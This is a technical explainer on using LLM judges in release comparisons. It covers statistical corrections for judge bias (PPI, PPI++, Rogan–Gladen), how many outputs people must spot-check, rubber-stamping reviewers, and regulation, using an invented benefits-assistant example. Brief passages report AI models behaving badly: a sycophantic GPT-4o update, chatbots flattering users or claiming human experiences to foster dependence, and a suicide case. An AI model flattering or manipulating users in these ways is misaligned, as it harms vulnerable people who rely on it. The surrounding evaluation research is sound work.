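| PPI | 48% | 40.9% to 55.1% |
| PPI++ | 48% | 42.0% to 54.0% |

Every corrected interval includes 50%, so the developers still don't know which version people prefer. The judge's 56% win rate was no evidence that the candidate is better.

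The gain from PPI++ is modest. Its interval is about as narrow as 267 human labels alone would give, so adding the judge's 1,800 extra verdicts helps about as much as adding 67 labels from advisers. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have narrowed the interval to 44.4% to 51.6%.

Arawjo suggests a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. A judge is worth using at about 0.4 or above, and too poor to use below 0.2. The benefits judge scores 0.28.

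### Which correction to use

Chen and colleagues recommend PPI++ or an equivalent method. They prove that, in large samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that the variance of PPI++ with the best weight is lower still. In their three sets of Claude Opus 4 comparisons, they used human labels for 10% of the data, or 41 to 49 pairs. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to help much in deciding which model is better.

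Even with PPI++, these judges seem to have added little or nothing to the human labels. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 labels alone give a 90% interval roughly 25 points wide.

Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to give a more precise win rate than human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula requires both to be above about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

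Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because they have a different situation in mind. Human labels are expensive, so developers may collect them once and reuse them on later test sets, where the true win rate may have changed.

Suppose people prefer the next benefits candidate in 70% of pairs, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge would report a win rate of about 67.6%. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates would correct this to 70%, but PPI with the old 8-point error would lower it to 59.6%. The judge's average error has changed because there are now fewer pairs it can wrongly give to the candidate and more it can wrongly give to the incumbent.

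In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the test set's true score at 50% and varied the labelled sample's true score from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the PPI estimate was biased whenever the two scores differed.

The choice between Rogan–Gladen and PPI depends on what stays the same between the labelled pairs and the rest. Rogan–Gladen requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both, while PPI requires it to have the same average error. If the developers draw the labelled pairs at random from the comparison itself, both conditions hold, and PPI++ is better because it is more precise. Chen and colleagues assume such a sample and leave other cases to future work.

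PPI can also be adapted to data whose mix differs from that of the labeled sample. In the original PPI paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues used labels from 2013 to help count plankton in images from 2014. They used a version of the method that allowed for a change in the proportion of plankton.

### Error rates from an earlier release

Reusing old error rates saves a team's advisers time, but the judge's error rates may be different on the new candidate's answers. Suppose people prefer the next benefits candidate in 48% of pairs, but it writes longer answers and the judge's specificity falls from 69% to 60%. The judge's win rate for the candidate would be 60.8%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates would give 57%, 9 points too high. The fall in specificity added 4.8 points to the judge's win rate, and dividing by the old J of 0.526 nearly doubled that error.

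Fiedler (2026) tested this with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He treated Qwen 2.5 7B as an incumbent with existing labels and Gemma 3 12B as a challenger with none. Both models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, and judges assessed their reasoning with the final answer removed.

On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with Qwen's error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, so the correction made the error much larger and the interval excluded the true difference. The judge could barely tell Gemma's good reasoning from its bad reasoning, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

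PPI++ with separate labels for each model at least correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 15-point lead was too high. Fiedler advises developers with a judge this poor to make a weaker claim, whichever correction they use.

Developers who compared J on the two models' answers would have seen a warning in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics the two models were almost tied and the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the borrowed error rates put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's sensitivity did differ by more than chance, at 89% for Gemma and 95% for Qwen, so developers should compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as J. The same equation applies to a pairwise release comparison, but the errors there might be smaller or larger, because these tests used small models and judges that graded one answer at a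 time.

PPI++ can still give a biased win rate when the human labels were collected on another model's outputs. Fiedler shows that only a weight of 1/J removes this bias, and that this weight turns the PPI++ formula into Rogan–Gladen.

Old error rates can also go out of date if the supplier updates the judge without notice, as Norman and colleagues warn. The developers could label some new pairs to check the old rates, but if they choose those pairs at random, they can use the new labels for the correction itself.

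### Faults in the human labels

Both corrections treat people's verdicts as the truth. If the advisers tend to prefer longer answers, the corrected win rate will include that preference, and a larger sample won't remove it.

Labels that follow the judge's verdicts too closely make the correction too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls people towards it. Suppose the benefits advisers had seen the judge's verdicts and agreed with half of its mistakes in each direction. The sample would then show 16 errors in the candidate's favour and 8 in the incumbent's, and PPI would correct the win rate to 52% instead of 48%, so the candidate would again seem to be ahead.

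The developers can cause a similar problem by tuning the judge on the same labels they use in the correction. If they read the 48 disagreements and rewrite the judge's instruction until it gets those pairs right, its average error will fall more on the sample than on the other 1,800 pairs. Arawjo compares this to adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, and advises developers to tune the judge on separate labels.

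### Samples that are not random

The advisers' 200 pairs represent the other 1,800 only because the developers chose them at random. If the developers had chosen pairs where the judge's explanation looked doubtful, the judge would probably have made more mistakes on those pairs than on the rest, and its average error on them could have been larger or smaller than its average error on all 2,000.

Developers can check some topics more heavily if they fix each pair's chance of selection beforehand and weight its label by one over that chance. For example, if they check one in two disability questions and one in twenty of the others, each disability label counts as 2 pairs and every other label counts as 20.

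Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, use weights of this kind for sites that choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes. They also prove that, if the judge is imperfect, such a site must keep some random sampling to get valid results, because no weight can make up for pairs that had no chance of selection.

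A judge may also be more accurate on some questions than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in its estimate, and one version lets them vary between groups of answers. The benefits team could use separate error rates for short and long answers, or for housing and disability questions, but each rate would then be based on fewer labels.

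The 48% leaves out the 300 tied pairs. Lee and colleagues extend their correction to more than two verdicts by replacing sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each human verdict. To use this version, the benefits developers would have to draw their sample from all 2,300 pairs, let the advisers declare ties, and collect enough labels of each kind to estimate the table's nine rates.

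## Why a minimum share is checked by people, and how large it should be

In the invented comparison, advisers checked 200 of the 2,300 pairs of benefits answers. With their verdicts taken into account, the candidate's win rate fell from 56% to about 48%, too close to 50% to tell which model was better. But no rule required these checks, so the developers could have asked for only 20, or released the candidate on the judge's verdicts alone.

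The *spot-check fraction* is the share of all comparisons judged by both people and the LLM judge, here 8.7%. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, found "very little guidance" on how much human review a test should keep.

### The argument for a floor

The case for a fixed minimum, or floor, rests on four premises:

1. LLM judges make systematic errors.
2. Those errors change from one candidate to the next.
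3. Only new human labels show what the errors are this time.
4. When a deadline is close, an optional check shrinks, sometimes to nothing.

If all four hold, developers should fix a minimum before the comparison starts.

#### Better judges

Judges are improving, but developers still need human votes to tell whether a judge's win rate is accurate, as the test by Chen and colleagues showed. A better judge reduces the number of labels developers need, once they have measured how good it is.

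#### Errors that change with the candidate

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used strong models to mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. If a benefits candidate is more accurate than the judge, the judge may therefore miss part of the improvement.

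A judge may also miss more successes when the records of a model's work are longer. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded AI agents on web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and length may not be the cause. Still, a candidate that takes more steps than the incumbent could look worse to such a judge even if it succeeds as often.

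The argument for a minimum share is harder to make for small updates. Changing one line of a prompt may not change the judge's errors, and Fiedler accepts reusing old error rates once developers have shown that they are stable for a given judge and set of models, but showing this requires labels on both models. In his biology test, reusing one model's error rates also failed with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, which was better at telling right answers from wrong. The corrected result put the new model 22 points behind when it was 5 points ahead. A small update may justify a smaller sample, but developers still need some labels to find out whether the judge treats the new answers differently.

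#### More judges instead of people

A larger panel of LLM judges is the cheapest alternative to people. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The models made many of the same mistakes, so by one measure the panel was worth only about two independent votes. By another, which compares the panel's spread of answers with people's, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than four people. Comparing two pieces of advice is a different task, but shared mistakes would limit a panel there too.

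Asking one judge several times and taking the majority answer can lower accuracy. If a judge is right only 40% of the time on some kind of answer, a majority vote over three independent runs is right about 35% of the time. Ameur and colleagues show that voting moves accuracy further from 50%, whether it started above or below.

They also simulated combining the verdicts of three different judges without any human labels. When the judges erred independently, the estimated success rate was off by an average of 0.9 points. This error rose to 3.4 points as the judges came to share more mistakes. When people checked a random 10% of the items, it stayed below 1 point throughout.

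The third premise is still slightly too strong, because code can expose some of a judge's mistakes, such as preferring an answer with the wrong appeal deadline. But the developers need people to find its mistakes on the advice questions, which are the reason for using a judge.

#### Deadlines

The evidence that deadlines lead teams to cut human checks is indirect. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some people who test new models for dangerous abilities now get days before a release, when they used to get weeks. These testers are mostly outside specialists, but a product team with a launch date has the same reason to cut whatever takes longest.

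A minimum number of checks doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to give such checks more weight and to let them block a release even when the metrics look good.

A minimum share also has drawbacks. At three minutes a pair, 200 checks take ten hours of advisers' time, which is a lot for a change as small as correcting a typing error in a prompt. A team can set a lower minimum for minor changes, as long as it defines "minor" beforehand. People may also do no more checks than the minimum requires, and tired advisers can meet it by rushing.

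#### Why the number comes first

Fixing the number of human labels in advance also helps avoid a statistical error. If the developers look at the result after every few labels and stop as soon as it seems decisive, they will often stop on a difference that is due to chance.

Ameur and colleagues simulated this by recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the simulations. A *confidence sequence*, a kind of interval that allows for repeated looks, contained it every time in 99.5%. Confidence sequences are wider, so a team that can commit to a number of checks in advance gets a more precise answer from an ordinary interval.

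### Three jobs for a spot-check

People may check a comparison to estimate the win rate, to detect changes in the judge, or to find faults that nobody expected. Each purpose needs a different sample.

For the win rate, the developers need a random sample from the current comparison, because it has to represent the pairs that nobody checked.

A team can check whether the judge itself has changed by rerunning it on pairs that people have already labelled. If its verdicts have shifted, the supplier may have updated the model. This check needs no new human labels, but it doesn't test how the judge handles the new candidate's answers. At Dropbox, Kulkarni and colleagues also labelled a fresh sample every few weeks, separately from the checks before each release. When the judge's verdicts had drifted from people's, they changed its prompt or replaced its model.

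A selected sample can measure a judge's agreement with people more accurately than a random one. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) first had several other models judge all the items, which costs little. They then drew 20 random subsets and had people label the one where the judge's agreement with those models was closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Compared with using a single random subset, this reduced the average error in estimating the judge's agreement with people by 18.7%, and the same accuracy took 32.5% fewer labels. The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average, so developers still need a random sample to correct a win rate.

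Finding unexpected faults takes open-ended reading. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's *AI Evals*, a guide drawn from teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, advises against writing a detailed rubric first, because reviewers with a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it and people change their minds about what a good answer is as they read. The guide suggests writing free-form notes on at least 100 varied records, grouping the notes, and continuing until new records reveal no new kinds of failure.

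An adviser asked only to pick the better of two answers could choose correctly 200 times and never mention that both versions send claimants to an office that has closed. Adding a comment box to the form lets advisers report some of these problems while they check the random sample.

### A count and a share

If people must check 5% of comparisons, the precision of their results depends on the size of the test suite. They would check 10 pairs in a suite of 200 and 1,000 in a suite of 20,000. If they prefer each model about half the time, the margin of error on the new model's win rate is about ±31 percentage points with 10 checks, which is almost useless, and a fairly precise ±3 points with 1,000.

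The number of pairs that people check matters, but the size of the suite makes little difference unless they check a large part of it.

Checking only 5% of the 2,300 pairs would have given the benefits developers too few human checks. The judge overstated the candidate's win rate by 8 points. With 115 checks, the margin of error on that figure would have been about ±9 points, so the overstatement could have been due to chance. With 200 checks, the margin was just under ±7 points, smaller than the 8-point overstatement.

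The minimum should therefore include a fixed number of checks, but that number alone can be too small for a large suite. If a suite has 20,000 pairs spread evenly over 100 topics, 200 checks cover each topic about twice, while checking 5% of the pairs covers each about ten times.

Even then, a random sample can miss a small topic. If 20 of the pairs concern carers' benefits, a random 5% sample has a 36% chance of including none. Applying the share within each topic, and rounding up, prevents this.

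A share is also easy to enforce. Software can block a release until people have labeled the required share, and the number of checks rises with the size of the suite without anyone renegotiating it. The benefits team might require people to check at least 200 random pairs and at least 5% of the pairs in every topic. If a suite has fewer than 200 pairs, people check all of them.

### How many checks a given precision takes

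Kim offers a way to choose how many items people rate in a *two-stage design*, where the judge rates every item and people rate a random subset. The estimate combines both sets of ratings, much as PPI does. It remains valid even if the judge is poor, because the developers control which items people see.

The *effective sample size*, n\*, is the number of human labels alone that would give the same precision as the human and judge labels together:

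1/n\* = (1/N) × [1 + ((1 − f)/f) × (1 − R²)]

N is the number of items the judge rates, and f is the fraction of those that people also rate. R² is the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. It ranges from 0, when the judge's ratings don't help predict people's, to 1, when they predict them perfectly.

If n is the number of human labels, then f = n/N, and the formula simplifies to:

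1/n\* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

The judge's labels reduce the first term, which covers the part of people's ratings that the judge can predict. Only human labels reduce the second term. With unlimited judge labels, the first term disappears and n falls to its minimum, n\*(1 − R²).

In Kim's main example, a team wants the precision of 200 human labels and has a judge with an R² of 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human labels are enough, or about 3% of the items. If it rates only 400, Kim says that 100 are enough, and the formula gives a minimum of 93, or about 23%. The required share is about seven times as large in the second case, but the number of labels rises by less than half. However many items the judge rates, the team needs at least 60 human labels.

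Judging more items saves few human labels when the judge is weak. Kim considers a target precision equal to that of 100 human labels alone, and doubles the judged items from 200 to 400. This reduces the human labels needed from 33 to 25 if the judge's R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

The benefits judge has an R² of about 0.28. The advisers checked 200 of the 2,000 pairs in which the judge picked a winner, so f is 10%, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 267, the same as for PPI++. Even with millions of judge verdicts, the 200 checks would give an effective sample size of no more than 278.

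The table shows the formula's results for 2,000 judged pairs when people like the two versions about equally. Label counts are rounded to the nearest 10.

| Margin of error wanted | Human labels with no judge | With the benefits judge (R² 0.28) | With a better judge (R² 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±6 points | 270 | 200 | 90 |
| ±5 points | 380 | 290 | 130 |
| ±3 points | 1,070 | 900 | 510 |

With the benefits judge, advisers would have to check almost half of the pairs to get within 3 points. If they can't manage that many, the developers can improve the judge or accept a wider margin.

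The method's main weakness is that a team has to know R² before it starts. The team would usually estimate it from a small pilot, and Kim warns that an overestimate leads to too few human labels. If the benefits team had assumed an R² of 0.7 and collected only 65 labels, its effective sample size would have been 89 instead of the intended 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R². Setting a fixed minimum number of human labels also protects against a pilot that overestimates R².

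The formula assumes that each person's rating is correct and that each item has only one rater. It also covers only the precision of an average, so a sample large enough to estimate the win rate may be far too small to reveal a rare but serious fault.

### Rare faults

If a fault appears in a share p of the candidate's answers, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains at least one example is:

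1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the benefits candidate gives a dangerous answer to one question in 200. If people check 200 answers, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. With 10 checks the chance is 5%, and reaching 95% would take about 600 checks.

If people check 200 answers and find no example of a fault, the fault could still affect up to about 1.5% of answers, or roughly one claimant in 67, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of checks.

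These figures assume that advisers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, the 63% falls to 39%. Judge verdicts don't help here the way they do with the win rate, because a judge that hasn't been told to look for the fault may prefer the answers that contain it.

### Random and targeted checks

Random checks often miss rare faults, so the developers could also ask advisers to check the pairs most likely to contain one. These could include pairs where two judges disagreed, the verdict reversed when the answers were swapped, or the judge reported low confidence.

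This finds more errors per hour, but it misses errors that the judges all make with high confidence. Husain and Shankar similarly note that using a model to flag likely failures favours the problems it can already detect. They recommend including some random records in every batch.

A targeted sample also distorts the win rate unless the developers weight the labels, as they would if they checked some topics more heavily. Suppose that a second judge disagrees with the first on 200 of the 2,000 benefits pairs. The developers send advisers a random half of those and one in 18 of the other 1,800, which makes 100 of each. The results, again invented, might be:

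| | Disputed pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 200 | 1,800 |
| Pairs checked | 100 | 100 |
| People prefer the candidate | 30 | 50 |
| Weight of each label | 2 | 18 |
| Weighted wins for the candidate | 60 | 900 |

The candidate wins 80 of the 200 checked pairs (40%) without weights, and 960 of 2,000 (48%) with them. The unweighted figure is too low because disputed pairs make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the comparison.

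The weights remove the distortion but make the result less precise. Nine-tenths of the result depends on the 100 undisputed labels, so the margin of error is about ±9 points, compared with ±7 for 200 labels chosen at random. If some pairs have a very small chance of selection, a single label can dominate the result, because a pair with a 1% chance would count 100 times. Ameur and colleagues therefore give every item a minimum chance of selection.

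They also tested how much the estimate improves when people check the items whose human verdict is hardest to predict. In their simulation, the variance of the estimate was less than 8% higher with random checks than with the best possible allocation. If the aim is to estimate a win rate, a simple random sample may be good enough, and the developers can choose a separate targeted batch to look for faults.

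Checking randomly selected cases keeps the estimate accurate even when the judges are bad. In another simulation, with four agents, Ameur and colleagues compared random checks with reusing a judge's average error rates from earlier labels. With reused error rates, the average error in the estimated success rate was as high as 24.5 points, and the four agents never came out in the right order in 250 attempts. With random checks, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent. These results come from partly artificial data, and the method still needs testing on real agents and live judges.

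*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports the same kind of protection. Its intervals stayed valid when the simulated judges were biased, when they shared most of their errors, and when they all failed on the same 8% of items. Poor judges only increased the number of human labels the method needed.

### What developers do now

Published figures for human checking are scarce, and they mix counts with percentages.

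| Source | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Review before each Dropbox release | 5–10% of the regression suite |
| Husain and Shankar | Quick review after a significant change | 20–50 outputs |
| Husain and Shankar | Search for new kinds of failure, usually every 2–4 weeks | At least 100 new records |
| Husain and Shankar | Testing a judge on one kind of failure | 100–200 labelled examples |
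| Ameur and colleagues | Estimating success rates in simulations | 10–12% of items |
| *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference* | Estimation with simulated judges | 5%, 10% or 15%, meaning 500, 1,000 or 1,500 labels |

The Dropbox figure is the closest to a real release rule, but the company has not published the size of its suite. Dropbox runs about 150 standard queries on every proposed code change. On a suite of that size, 5–10% would be 8 to 15 answers, which is enough to notice a judge that fails completely but far too few to correct a win rate. In the simulated tests, 5% was 500 labels.

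Husain and Shankar mostly recommend a number of outputs to check rather than a percentage, and they present their numbers as opinions about what usually works. Reviewing the 20 to 50 outputs they suggest is meant to take half an hour and show a developer what has gone wrong. That sample is too small to estimate a win rate reliably, since even 50 labels leave a margin of about ±14 points.

For the benefits assistant, 200 random checks is a reasonable minimum. That was enough to show that the judge favoured the candidate, and a fault that appears in none of the checks probably affects no more than about 1.5% of answers. The sample was too small to show which version people prefer, and an assistant that affects people's income may need more checks.

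### Reviewers who approve the judge's verdict

A team can nominally meet any minimum share by showing advisers the judge's verdict and asking them to confirm it. Dietz's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls the result the rubber-stamp effect and warns that it is more likely when reviewers are overloaded or short of time, which are also the conditions that make a minimum necessary.

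*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect with 410 people recruited online, who labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston. Some participants saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and they adopted so many that the overall results changed significantly. The models also scored significantly higher when graded against these participants' labels.

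The suggestions did not save time. People took 54 seconds per New York quotation without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People also felt more confident in their answers when they had suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues included questions with obvious answers to check that people understood the task. People who saw suggestions failed these questions about as often as people who didn't, so a team can't rely on them to catch reviewers who accept suggestions without checking them.

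Wrong suggestions also influence people. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the last of three cases. The wrong assessment misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgment. The participants were not legal professionals, but officials may behave similarly. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Only about 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk reoffended.

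In a release comparison, approving the judge's verdicts without checking them would hide the judge's bias and make the result look more precise. If the advisers had approved all the verdicts, R² would have been 1. By Kim's formula, their 200 labels would then have appeared equivalent to 2,000, so careless checking would have produced the narrowest interval.

The main remedy is still to hide the judge's verdict until the adviser has chosen. Having a second adviser label some of the same pairs would also expose anyone who clicks at random.

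Judging without help is slow, however, and Dietz notes that people given a complex rubric often interpret it differently or miss relevant details. She suggests having experts list the facts a good answer must contain, then using a language model to check the answers for them. A benefits adviser could write down the deadline, the form and any related benefit for each question before reading either answer. Advisers could reuse the list for every later release until the rules change. But someone would have to check the model's matching, and the list would not include faults the adviser hadn't thought of, so advisers would still need to read some answers in full.

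## When systems that affect people need more human checking

The benefits assistant counts as a people-impacting system because its mistakes can cost claimants money. Taken literally, the term covers almost every system, since even a recipe assistant can make someone ill by giving too short a cooking time for chicken. Developers can narrow it by asking how much a likely mistake would harm the person relying on the answer, and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time to prevent that harm.

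### Hard cases

A benefits chatbot that only informs claimants still counts as people-impacting, even though an official decides each claim. If it gives a claimant the wrong appeal deadline, the claimant may never appeal, and then no official will see the mistake.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI. One entry, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

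The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim as high-risk, because the answers influence the decision. A system that matches people with suitable support services and pre-fills their applications is not high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate eligibility. Under the separate entry on credit scoring, the Commission excludes tools that show applicants how their answers could affect their chance of approval. By analogy, a chatbot that explains the rules to claimants is probably not high-risk. A public authority's chatbot that told individual claimants whether they qualified would be harder to classify.

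A tool that summarises job applicants' CVs for a recruiter is harder to classify. In its recruitment examples, the European Commission exempts software that organises CV information into a searchable database, but treats ranking and scoring as high-risk even when recruiters can overrule the result. A summariser gives no score, but it can leave out a qualification that would have earned the applicant an interview.

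The Commission exempts summaries of medical reports in benefit claims on the understanding that the case handler must still review the relevant information in the reports. Whether the CV summariser is people-impacting in practice likewise depends on whether recruiters still read the CVs. If a recruiter reads 300 summaries and opens 20 CVs, they have in effect decided the other 280 applications from the summaries alone. The developers can check this by counting how often recruiters open the original CVs.

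The third case is a general assistant that people ask for medical advice, whether or not its maker intended that. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 24% of 1,871 participants used language models for mental health. One person's use can also change over time. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenage boy who first went to ChatGPT for help with homework and later began to confide in it.

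Whether a system matches the Commission's examples of high-risk systems depends on what it is "intended" to do, so a general assistant can fall outside the list even if many people use it for health advice. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on the models' capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

In a release comparison, classifying uses makes more sense than classifying whole systems. Developers of a general assistant don't need extra checks on requests for poems, but they can put health questions in a separate part of the evaluation suite and apply stricter rules there.

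General benchmarks are a poor substitute for such tests. Huang and colleagues measured how often 26 models broke rules meant to stop chatbots from encouraging dependence or false intimacy, for example by flattering users or claiming human experiences. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of 3,147 checks, the lowest share of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did better than Grok on general benchmarks but failed more of these checks. The researchers chose messages likely to provoke failures, so the rates don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

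### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply to Annex III systems. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), one reason was that technical standards and national bodies for assessing compliance were late. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices start in 2028.

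Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers will have to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A non-inferiority margin fixed before the comparison would fit that description, although the rule does not mention comparing a new version with the old one. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that risk management must also continue throughout a system's life, with regular reviews. Developers therefore can't rely only on the tests they ran for the original release.

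The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rule on human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule its output and stop it. They must also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk. The rule gives a number only for biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These requirements apply to a system in use, and the rule does not specify how many test answers people should read before a release.

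It is still uncertain how regulators will check compliance with the oversight rule. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that advisers had entered 600 verdicts, but not that they had read the answers.

US federal agencies use a different category, "high-impact" AI, defined in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including tests before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The memorandum binds only federal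 agencies, so it would not cover a charity that runs a benefits chatbot.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI medical devices is the closest of the three to a release comparison. Under this guidance, a manufacturer applying to sell a device can also submit a plan for future changes. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The plan describes the changes, the tests and acceptance criteria for each, and the risks and benefits of the changed device compared with the unchanged one. The guidance is a set of recommendations, and a manufacturer can propose another approach.

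None of the three sets a percentage of test outputs that people must check, so developers have to work out their own based on the harm they are trying to prevent.

### When a wrong release costs more

If mistakes can harm people's finances or health, developers should tolerate less of a drop in performance from the old model to the new one. Ruling out a smaller drop takes more human labels.

In the invented comparison, 200 labels from advisers, combined with the judge's verdicts, put the candidate's win rate at 48%. At one-sided 95% confidence, that rules out a true win rate below about 43%. The makers of a film-recommendation chatbot might accept that. The benefits developers might refuse to release a model that people prefer in fewer than 45% of pairs. The table shows how many labels they would need if the estimate stayed at 48% and the judge's accuracy stayed the same.

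| Lowest acceptable win rate | Human labels needed | Share of the 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 200 | 10% |
| 44% | 320 | 16% |
| 45% | 600 | 30% |
| 46% | 1,590 | 80% |

At three minutes a pair, raising the limit from 43% to 45% triples the advisers' work from ten hours to thirty, and raising the limit to 46% increases it to about eighty. The hours rise this fast because the limit is getting closer to the estimate.

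Even 600 labels may not be enough. If people actually prefer the candidate 48% of the time, about half of all samples will give an estimate below 48%, and the candidate will fail in those cases. The developers would need about 1,600 labels to give it an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 490 if people liked it exactly as much as the incumbent. A tight margin therefore requires a manageable number of labels when the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, but far more when it is slightly worse.

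### When the subject needs expertise

An LLM judge might be less reliable on medicine or benefit law than on everyday questions. If so, its verdicts would need more correction. The evidence from healthcare is mixed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges on clinical or health tasks. In 13 studies that reported how often the judge agreed with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In 10 that reported Cohen's kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

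Those medians are respectable, so the review does not support the claim that judges generally fail on medical material. But they may overstate how well judges perform, because they come from a small share of the studies and researchers have more reason to publish results when a judge works.

In healthcare, LLM judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with clear criteria. One that checked facts in hospital summaries agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. Another, which assessed mental health counselling on more subjective criteria, reached 73% agreement.

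A good overall score can also miss a weakness in the judge. In one study, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. A team that tested its judge only on unaltered examples would have missed this drop.

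The review also describes errors that come from LLM judges' shallow grasp of the subject. Judges that assessed diagnosis codes confused long-standing conditions with new ones, and so overrated the models they were grading. Some judges of clinical summaries were poor at spotting invented facts, and in some cases their scores followed experts' ratings less closely than an older automatic measure of text similarity did.

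#### Replies to users with psychosis

Reese and colleagues tested LLM judges on a subject where a bad answer could be dangerous. They took published case descriptions of people with delusions or hallucinations, rewrote 16 of them as messages to a chatbot, and collected replies from four models. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it suggested professional help and whether it validated the delusion. Two people answered the questions for all 64 replies, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. They then settled their disagreements to produce a single set of labels.

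Three models then judged the same replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the human labels, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74, so the panel was no better than Gemini alone.

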